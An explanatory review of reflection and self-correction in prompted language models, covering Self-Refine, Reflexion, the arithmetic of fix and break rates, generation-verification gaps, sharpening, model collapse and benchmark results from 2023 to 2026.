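# Reflection in Prompted Language Models and the Requirements for Autonomous Self-Improvement

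## What reflection prompting is, and what would make its gains durable

Reflection means prompting a large language model to examine its own output or past attempts and to use what it writes in a further attempt. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text; chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Researchers began publishing named reflection methods in 2023, and the early results looked a lot like learning. A model failed at a task, wrote down what had gone wrong, tried again and succeeded. Whether this is lasting learning depends on what happens to the written lesson afterwards and on where the information about the failure came from.

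### Prompts, context windows and weights

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. The model's reply depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. Prompting doesn't change the weights. Everything else the model can draw on is in its context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to "working memory".

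A correction typed into a chat therefore works only as long as it stays in that chat's context window. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". The model can use earlier turns only because the application sends them again with every new message. When a user starts a new conversation, the application sends none of those turns, and the correction is lost because it never changed the model itself.

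Developers work around this by storing text outside the model. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, and reads the results. It starts every session with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the model writes from corrections and discoveries. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes at the start of each session. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, documentation for developers who build their own agents, includes a standing instruction for the model to assume that its context might vanish at any moment, along with any progress not yet saved to a file.

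Researchers use the term "playbook" for a text of lessons that an agent builds up and rereads at the start of later tasks. Because a playbook is still prompt text, it has an effect only when a program loads it, and it takes up room in the context window. Anthropic also warns that models follow long instruction files less reliably. In *Position*, an argument about self-improving agents, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) classify such methods as training-free learning, as opposed to training-based learning, which changes the model's weights.

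### Self-Refine: one model drafts, criticises and revises

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave a single model three prompts. Write x for the task, M for the model, y₀ for the first draft and f₀ for the feedback on it:

- y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)
- f₀ = M(feedback prompt, x, y₀)
- y₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀)

The feedback and revision steps then repeat, with every earlier draft and critique kept in the prompt, until the feedback signals a stop or four rounds are complete. The prompts include worked examples of feedback that names the faulty phrase and proposes a concrete change. In one illustration, the first draft sums the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2, which the revision uses.

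Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and its score for writing text that includes 20 to 30 given words rose from 15 to 45. On school mathematics problems, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

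The same experiments suggest the reason is that the models judged their own work poorly, though they could revise it well enough. When the researchers used the answer key to limit revision to wrong mathematics answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 0.7. They also manually examined 35 failed runs in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of these runs and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The revision step mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

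Some of the larger gains also came partly from giving the model proper instructions only after the first draft. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran Self-Refine's word-inclusion task. With the original drafting prompt, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt into the drafting prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refining that draft lowered the score to 75.1. In a survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault elsewhere in Self-Refine. Some drafting prompts contained examples that did not match the task, while the later prompts were correct.

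*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a way to use extra computation while answering a question. The classification is fair because Self-Refine improves the current answer but carries nothing over to the next question.

### Reflexion: a written lesson for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory that persists between attempts. An actor, a language model prompted for the task, makes an attempt, and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt failed, a language model receives the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short critique of what went wrong and what to do differently. The program stores the critique, resets the task and starts the actor again with the critique in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the allowed attempts run out. Because context windows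 were small, the memory usually held only the last one to three critiques.

In one published example from AlfWorld, a text-based household simulation, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried and failed to switch on a lamp there. In its critique, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

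| Task | Model | Without reflection | With Reflexion | Signal of success between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 household tasks | GPT-3 | about 22 points lower | 130 tasks solved | the simulator, plus a hand-written rule for spotting stuck attempts |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions answered with Wikipedia searches | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | comparison with the correct answer |
| HumanEval, short Python problems | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% | tests that the model wrote itself |
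| MBPP, short Python problems | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% | tests that the model wrote itself |

The last column matters more than the HumanEval figure that made the method famous. In AlfWorld, a human-written rule triggered a critique when the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. In HotpotQA, the loop checked the answer against the answer key after every trial. For the programming problems, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the computer ran them. Each test calls a function with a given input and compares the output with an expected one.

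Those self-written tests also account for the drop on MBPP. A program that passed all of them was still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, so on MBPP the loop often stopped early with a wrong answer. Shinn and colleagues then tested versions of the method with parts removed on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method 68%. The result stayed at 60% with tests but no written critiques, and fell to 52% with critiques but no tests because the model kept editing programs that were already right. Eight points is only four problems out of 50, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

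Reflexion had other limits. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because performance was not improving, and the weaker open model starchat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. The method is still used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a popular architecture but notes that its simple memory can exceed the context window, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that can store three critiques.

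### Where the feedback comes from

Results from reflection are hard to compare without knowing what information the model received between attempts. Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision with no outside information. Most of Self-Refine falls into this category.

A loop that checks answers against correct labels and revises only the wrong ones can never spoil a right answer. In later experiments, the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Using labels this way holds the break rate at zero. Even random guesses would then raise the score, because the loop keeps every correct guess. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic, because anyone who has the answers doesn't need the model. Huang and colleagues found that the gains on reasoning tasks vanished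 when they removed the labels. Reflexion's critiques did more than allow extra guesses, though. Shinn and colleagues report that on HotpotQA, plain retries solved none of the questions that the model had failed the first time.

Tests and tools supply feedback that is available in ordinary use. For example, a compiler reports an error, a search engine returns a page that contradicts a claim, or a simulator shows that a lamp did not turn on. Reflexion's self-written unit tests fall between this kind of feedback and intrinsic self-correction, because the computer runs the program but the model guesses the expected outputs.

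Feedback can also come from another model or from a person. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds on models repairing their own failed programs. GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's explanations of its bugs than with its own. When human programmers explained the bugs in place of GPT-4, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. These gains are useful, but they relied on knowledge from outside the model being tested, so they are poor evidence that a model can improve itself.

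### Three tests of a durable gain

A gain from reflection is durable if it meets three conditions:

1. It exceeds what plain retries of equal cost would give.
2. It carries over to tasks that played no part in producing the lesson.
3. It lasts after the context is cleared or the model replaced.

The first condition exists because language models answer with some randomness. Five requests may produce five different programs, and if a test suite can pick out a working one, the success rate rises with no reflection at all. Olausson and colleagues therefore counted every program that the repair process generated and compared its success rate with how often at least one of the same number of fresh, independent programs passed. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, repair worked better for GPT-4 when it started from a larger, more varied set of first attempts and made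 fewer repairs to each. Ten first attempts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh programs, while two first attempts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh programs.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made the same kind of comparison for Reflexion and two other agents on HumanEval, but measured cost in dollars. Their baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until a program passed the problem's example tests. The best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than this baseline, and Reflexion cost over 50% more. Kapoor and colleagues leave open the possibility that reflection might help on harder programming work. The APPS results hint at this, since GPT-3.5 gained most from repair on the competition-level problems. An earlier, milder test compared Self-Refine with four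 plain drafts from ChatGPT. Human judges preferred Self-Refine's output to all four, but Huang and colleagues count seven model calls for a run of Self-Refine on the word-inclusion task, so four drafts are a weak baseline.

The second condition is that a reflection must contain a lesson that applies to other tasks, not just the answer to one. "The lamp is on desk 1" describes one simulated room and helps only in that room. The Reflexion experiments scored repeated attempts at the same task, so their results don't show whether the reflections help on new tasks.

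The third depends partly on storage. A note in a file lasts beyond the conversation and can last beyond the model, though a different model may not need the advice or may follow it badly. A change to the weights doesn't have to be reloaded, but it applies only to that model, so someone has to repeat the training when the developer introduces a successor.

An invented example shows how a gain can meet the first condition but not the other two. Suppose a program must read dates from a company's export file, in which 03/04/2025 means 3 April. The instructions omit this, and the model nearly always puts the month first. If a fresh attempt passes the supplied tests one time in ten, three fresh attempts have a 27% chance of including a success (1 − 0.9³). Reflection uses the same three calls for a draft, a critique and a revision. When the draft fails, the test result shows that the program returned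 4 March instead of 3 April, the model infers in its critique that the day comes first, and the revision passes, say, eight times in ten. The overall chance of success is then 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), far higher than the 27% from plain retries.

The next file comes from an American supplier and writes dates with the month first. The lesson doesn't help with this file, and will probably cause a mistake if it is still in the prompt. A broader lesson, such as checking the date order against a few sample rows, might have carried over, but the loop rewarded only success on the first file. The user then closes the session without saving the note, so when they request the original export tomorrow, the chance of success is back to one in ten. Saving the note to a project file would prevent that loss, but the lesson still wouldn't work on the American file.

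### Metacognition and the improvement loop

A model would need something closer to metacognition to notice that the broader lesson was needed and to write it. Metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge, reasoning and learning, and using the results to guide them. Liu and van der Schaar place Reflexion a level below this because it uses feedback on past attempts to do better at a particular task. Its designers decided in advance when the model should reflect, how much it could store and what would count as success.

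An improvement loop is a repeated cycle of proposing a change to a system, testing it, and keeping what works. In Reflexion, the change is a paragraph in a prompt, but it could also be a playbook, the code around a model, or the model's weights. If AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop still better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

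## When a second look can help in theory, and what limits a model that judges itself

Whether a second look helps, and how much more repeated revision could help, depends on how often a revision corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right before a revision, f the fix rate and b the break rate. After the revision, the right answers are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

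a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The score therefore changes by (1 − a)f − ab, so it rises only if f is more than a/(1 − a) times b. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the fix rate has to be more than three times the break rate, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A model that starts at 95% and breaks more than one in 19 of its correct answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

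If both rates stay constant over repeated passes, the score approaches the point where fixes and breaks cancel out. Setting (1 − a)f equal to ab gives the limit:

a* = f/(f + b)

Each pass multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − f − b, so the starting accuracy stops mattering in the long run. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this result and tested it on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They estimated the rates from a single revision, and the predicted curves closely matched the scores over five rounds.

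Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, gets very different results on two of the tasks in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* On SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it first scored 75.64%. Revision then fixed 17.9% of all the puzzles and broke none. Since 24.36% had been wrong, the fix rate is 17.9/24.36, or 73.5%. With a break rate of zero, repeated revision at the same fix rate would approach 100% accuracy, reaching about 98% after the second revision.

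On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Haiku scored 35%. Revision fixed 12.75% of all questions and broke 13.25%, so the score fell by only half a point even though about a quarter of the answers switched between right and wrong. The fix rate is 12.75/65, or 19.6%, and the break rate is 13.25/35, or 37.9%, which puts the limit at about 34%. Haiku started above that, so more passes at these rates can't help.

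These limits are extrapolations, because Stav and colleagues ran one revision per question. The true break rate on SAT may be above zero even though the sample had no breaks, and a rate of 1% would lower the limit to 98.7%. The type of task may not explain the whole contrast, because the prompts also differed. On BBEH, the model wrote a separate critique before revising.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted fixes and breaks for 29 open-weight models. Two of the results, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), show how much the starting accuracy matters.

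| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | After one revision | Limit at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73.5% | 0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

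The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one was far less likely to spoil a right answer. But the larger model's score fell by a point while the smaller one's rose by more than 25, because the larger model started with few wrong answers to fix and many right ones it could spoil. Part of the smaller model's gain may come from better formatting. Its starting score of 17.4% is very low for that model on school mathematics, and Zhang warns that the way a program extracts answers can alter such results.

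Scores before and after revision often aren't enough to calculate the share of wrong answers a model fixes or the share of right answers it breaks. In the 2023 experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich calculates that the revision broke between 8 and 17 right answers. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the fix rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

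### Why real rates drift

The formula treats every wrong answer as equally fixable. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Fifty are arithmetic slips, which a revision fixes 80% of the time, and fifty come from misreading the question, which a revision never fixes. The first pass fixes 40 of the 100. That leaves 10 slips and 50 misreadings, so the second pass fixes 8 of 60, or 13%, and the third about 3%. If revisions never make a correct answer wrong, the formula predicts an eventual score of 100% from the first-pass rates, but 50 answers will stay wrong. Haiku's SAT limit may be too high for the same reason, since the remaining puzzles are ones it has already failed twice.

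*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers some evidence that errors differ in this way. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's reached 68% by the third. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them lie in how the model set up the problem, and rereading seldom fixes those. If this holds for newer models, self-correction will help less as models improve.

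The theory of Yang and colleagues allows for some of this. They gave the model only its latest answer at each pass, so the chances of fixing or breaking the answer to any one question stayed the same from round to round. The average over many different questions may not follow the same curve, but they had to assume that it does. Their results suggest that the average stayed close to that curve for those models and tasks. Reitich found a case where averaging made predictions less accurate. On arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 7.1 percentage points when the mix of problems changed. Separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. In that test one model read another's worked solution, but the same arithmetic applies to self-correction.

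The break rate can also change from round to round. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight open-weight models judged their own answers every round and revised only those they judged wrong. Over the rounds, the models recognised a shrinking share of the right answers still in the loop. This is probably partly a selection effect, because right answers leave the loop when the model recognises them, so those that remain are mostly ones it has already mistaken for errors. The loop still did more good than harm overall, correcting 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and breaking 3.9% of the initially right ones.

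A model that is forced to keep revising can lose correct work even when it has outside evidence. In the code-repair experiments of *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), 82.0% of patches were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. Across those three revisions, 85.3% of the runs produced a correct patch at some point. A program that ran a reliable test after each revision and stopped at the first success would have kept those patches.

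### Whether rereading can add information

There is a more basic objection to intrinsic self-correction, which is that a model rereading its own output learns nothing new. Information theory makes this precise. Let T be the true answer, W everything the model has to go on (its weights and the question), and Y whatever it writes. Apart from chance, Y depends only on W. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

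I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; W)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A critique is more text generated from the same W, and so is a revised answer. Neither can contain more information about the truth than the weights and the question already did. A unit test can, because its result depends on whether the program actually works.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but reply that it limits only how much information there is, not how easily a model can get at it. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so being told them adds no information by the measure above. Finding them still takes work, whereas checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, finding values that satisfy a long formula in a SAT puzzle can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed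 solution only requires substituting it in. If a model's first answer is a guess and its second pass is a check, the extra computation can bring out an answer that the weights already determined.

The reply works only if the model can produce a better answer once it knows that the first was wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concluded that models of the time could mostly do this and struggled mainly to find the mistake. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered four-option questions and then learned whether their first answer was right. After a wrong answer, guessing at random among the other three options would succeed 33.3% of the time. Most of the models did worse than this, so finding the mistake was not their only problem. In separate runs of up to five unaided passes,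 the information gained fell to nearly zero after the first revision.

### The generation–verification gap

Whether checking is easier than finding depends on the model as well as the task. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. Take a generator G, which writes answers, and a verifier V, which scores them. Let J(G) be the average true score of G's answers, and let G_V be the same answers after reweighting by V's scores:

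G_V(y | x) ∝ G(y | x) · w(V(x, y))

Here x is the question, y an answer, and w a rule that turns scores into weights. The simplest rule gives an answer weight 1 if its score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, which amounts to throwing out the low-scoring answers. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain:

gap(G, V) = J(G_V) − J(G)

In self-improvement, G and V are the same model. Suppose it writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and its check keeps 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 answers it keeps, 75% are right, compared with 60% of the original 100, so the gap is 15 percentage points. A check that kept right and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero, however confident its verdicts sounded. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. This makes comparisons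 between weak and strong models fairer, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

They measured the gap on Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024, with 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one under nearly every method of checking, even though they got a fair number of answers right. When the model reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in the model's original training, but the absolute gap did not. When they paired different models, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. These two effects oppose each other when a single model improves at both tasks.

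Models of every size showed almost no gap on trivia questions. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one point. A model that doesn't know who won an election has no easy way to check its guess, so the reply about extra computation fails for trivia.

Sudoku is the opposite case in principle, because a finished grid is easy to check, but checking can still be hard for a particular model. On 4 × 4 puzzles, only the largest models, with 70 billion weights or more, had a notable gap. Qwen2 72B got 9% of its attempts right, and filtering raised this to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect the reason is that models see plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus.

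### Sharpening

Generating and filtering a large batch of answers every time takes a lot of computation. Huang, Block and colleagues studied how a model could be trained to give its highest-scoring answer directly, which they call sharpening. The model scores its own responses with some measure of confidence, and training shifts its output towards the high-scoring ones. For most of their mathematics, the measure is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. On nearly every prompt, a sharpened model gives the response to which the original model assigned the highest probability.

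Training a model on its own most probable responses can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time and answers B and C 30% each. A batch of ten responses has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of containing A, and choosing the most probable response in the batch then selects A. After training on such choices, the model gives A almost every time, even when it generates only one response. The procedure never checks whether A is right, so accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100% if it is, but falls from 30% to nearly zero if the right answer is B.

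A model needs training to give the response to which it already assigns the highest probability because it writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose 60% of responses begin with "Yes" and then continue in twelve equally likely ways, while the other 40% begin with "No" and are identical. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to a "Yes" response with a probability of 5% and misses the "No" response at 40%. This method is guaranteed to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above 50%. In general, finding it can require an impractically long search, although the model can easily compute the probability of any given response. Factoring has the same difference between finding an answer and checking one.

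The theory's main assumption, called coverage, is that the original model already produces its best response reasonably often. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the most probable response. If p is one in a thousand, a model needs about a thousand samples to produce that response once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this average. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can avoid this requirement by exploring unusual responses, but the proof needs further assumptions about the model's structure. The clearest example of a model that meets these assumptions is a simple linear one, which is very different from a real language model.

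The theorems guarantee convergence on the response the model rates highest, but they do not establish the larger assumption that this response is correct. The experiments suggest that confidence is a useful but inconsistent guide to correctness. They used small models of the time, such as Phi-3.5 Mini and Mistral 7B, along with GPT-3.5. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat a single random response on every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat stepwise choice. More samples sometimes made things worse, either because a weak model's confidence was a poor sign of correctness or because the method favoured short responses with too little reasoning.

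Training on the chosen responses raised Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy by 19% relative to stepwise choice on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point in each training run. On most questions, at least one of the 50 responses was right. Guessing would do as well on yes-or-no questions, but for mathematics this suggests that the models could produce many right answers that were missed when choosing by the models' own confidence.

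### When self-made training data degrades a model

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. The simplest cause is chance. Suppose one in 100 of a model's answers uses a rare but correct method, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of those answers. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them uses the method. A successor that imitates its training data exactly would then never use it, and neither would any later model trained only on that successor's output. Real models generalise from their training data, so the loss is less abrupt, but rare answers still tend to disappear.

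Fresh data counters this by restoring rare answers. If 50 of the 100 examples in each generation came from the original source, the lost method would have about a 40% chance of returning in each generation (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The no-new-information argument also doesn't apply to fresh data, which comes from outside the model.

Filtering also helps by changing the ratio of right to wrong answers. If a check keeps a share r of the right answers and s of the wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by r/s. The check in the earlier example kept 75% of the right answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones, so it doubled the odds. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, if each new model copied the filtered answers perfectly and the check stayed equally good. Filtering doesn't change accuracy when r equals s, though the data still loses variety, and it lowers accuracy when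 r is less than s.

A reliable outside check, such as running a program's tests, keeps r/s high as long as the tests are sound. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reliable verifier prevented collapse. Their own experiments tested the harder case, in which the model is its own verifier. Four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, repeatedly answered school mathematics problems, filtered their answers and trained on what was left. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for all four. Some of the early improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

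The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones. Filtering can't reverse this, because it only removes answers. Liu and van der Schaar treat the vanishing gap as a weakness of any fixed improvement loop. In their account, the model gets better at solving the tasks but its ability to judge solutions doesn't keep up, so the loop continues with a check that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

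## Experiments on revising a single answer

In the simplest test of reflection, a model answers a question, then checks and revises its answer, and researchers compare the scores of the two versions. These experiments have produced opposite results since 2023. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what information the second prompt included and what the revised answer was compared with.

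### The first controlled tests

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a revision loop. In both, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In the first version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the second, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The tasks were GSM8K, HotpotQA without search, and CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

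| Model and task | First answer | After revision with the answer key | After two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The largest gain with the answer key was on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers. This is not much better than guessing. Each question has five options, so two different random guesses among the other four would fix 50%.

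Without the answer key, all six scores fell. The steepest fall, GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, is probably partly due to the review prompt, which came from earlier work and asked the model to find problems with its answer. A model that follows this instruction literally will look for problems even in a correct answer, and the wrong options on that test are plausible enough to switch to. Huang and colleagues also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. After one round of revision, Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the prompt. None of the prompts raised either model's score on GSM8K or CommonSenseQA.

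Some revisions worked. In one problem, a host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags. On review, it identified the double counting and corrected the answer to 12. Such corrections were less common than changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

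Asking a model to think again can suggest that its first answer was wrong. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) avoids this hint. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to a question and a critique of each, then read all the answers and critiques and gave a new answer. In a control condition, it read a similar set of answers without critiques, to isolate the effect of the critiques.

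The critiques improved results on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers gave 66.8 for a single answer, 60.7 for the control and 72.8 with critiques. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions that the researchers marked by hand, accuracy was 80.3% for a single answer, 80.8% for the control and 76.2% with critiques. The critiques also increased the number of model calls from five to nine. This extra computation might explain part of the TruthfulQA gain, but HotpotQA accuracy fell despite it.

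Li and colleagues traced the HotpotQA result to how many of the four answers were right. On questions that people had rated easy, critiques helped only when most but not all of the answers were wrong. On hard questions, they usually helped unless all four were right. Without critiques, the model mostly followed the majority of its own answers. Critiques weakened this tendency, which helps when the majority is wrong but does harm when it is right. This fits the formula for revision, since a high starting accuracy means that few answers can be corrected and many can be made wrong.

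### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the conflicting results in 2024 and found that researchers were often testing different claims under the same name. One claim is that a model can improve its own answers unaided, another is that it can do so with outside information, and a third is that its final answers are better than those other methods produce.

The first two claims need a comparison with what Kamoi and colleagues call the best possible initial response, a first answer produced with the same instructions, tools and effort as the revision. A system that searches the web only while correcting fails this condition, because it could have searched before answering. Several experiments on removing harmful content also fail, because only the second prompt asked for harmless text. Running a program's tests only during revision is fairer, since there is nothing to test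 until the model has written a program. The third claim needs a comparison with strong alternatives, such as generating many answers and taking a vote, but doesn't need a strong first answer.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself unaided on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name as a separate, simpler question.

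### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested that exception in June 2026, with newer models and six benchmarks. Two of these, the SAT logic puzzle and the BBEH collection of hard reasoning tasks, were introduced earlier. The third consists of the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The other three are word games. In Wordle and Hangman, the model guesses a hidden word, and in Codenames it gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others.

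Each cell in the table shows the score before and after one revision, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. Scores are percentages except for Wordle, which is scored from 0 to 1, and Codenames, which awards a point for each target word and deducts one for each wrong selection.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
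| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
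| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

In the last column, the HLE, Wordle and Hangman scores come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 Pro preview partway through.

These results are very different from those of 2023. Of the 35 scores, 31 rose, and the gain was significant on every benchmark when the models were pooled. The gain was largest on SAT, where Stav and colleagues calculate that revision removed an average of about 66% of the errors. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the SAT puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro corrected all its mistakes there, though it had made only about seven.

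Its gains elsewhere were small. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong first answer leaves less room to improve, and that a strong model may already correct itself while it reasons. Among the weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved on its first scores by an average of 47%, but most of this comes from Wordle, where it tripled a very low score. Its average gain over the other six rows is 20%.

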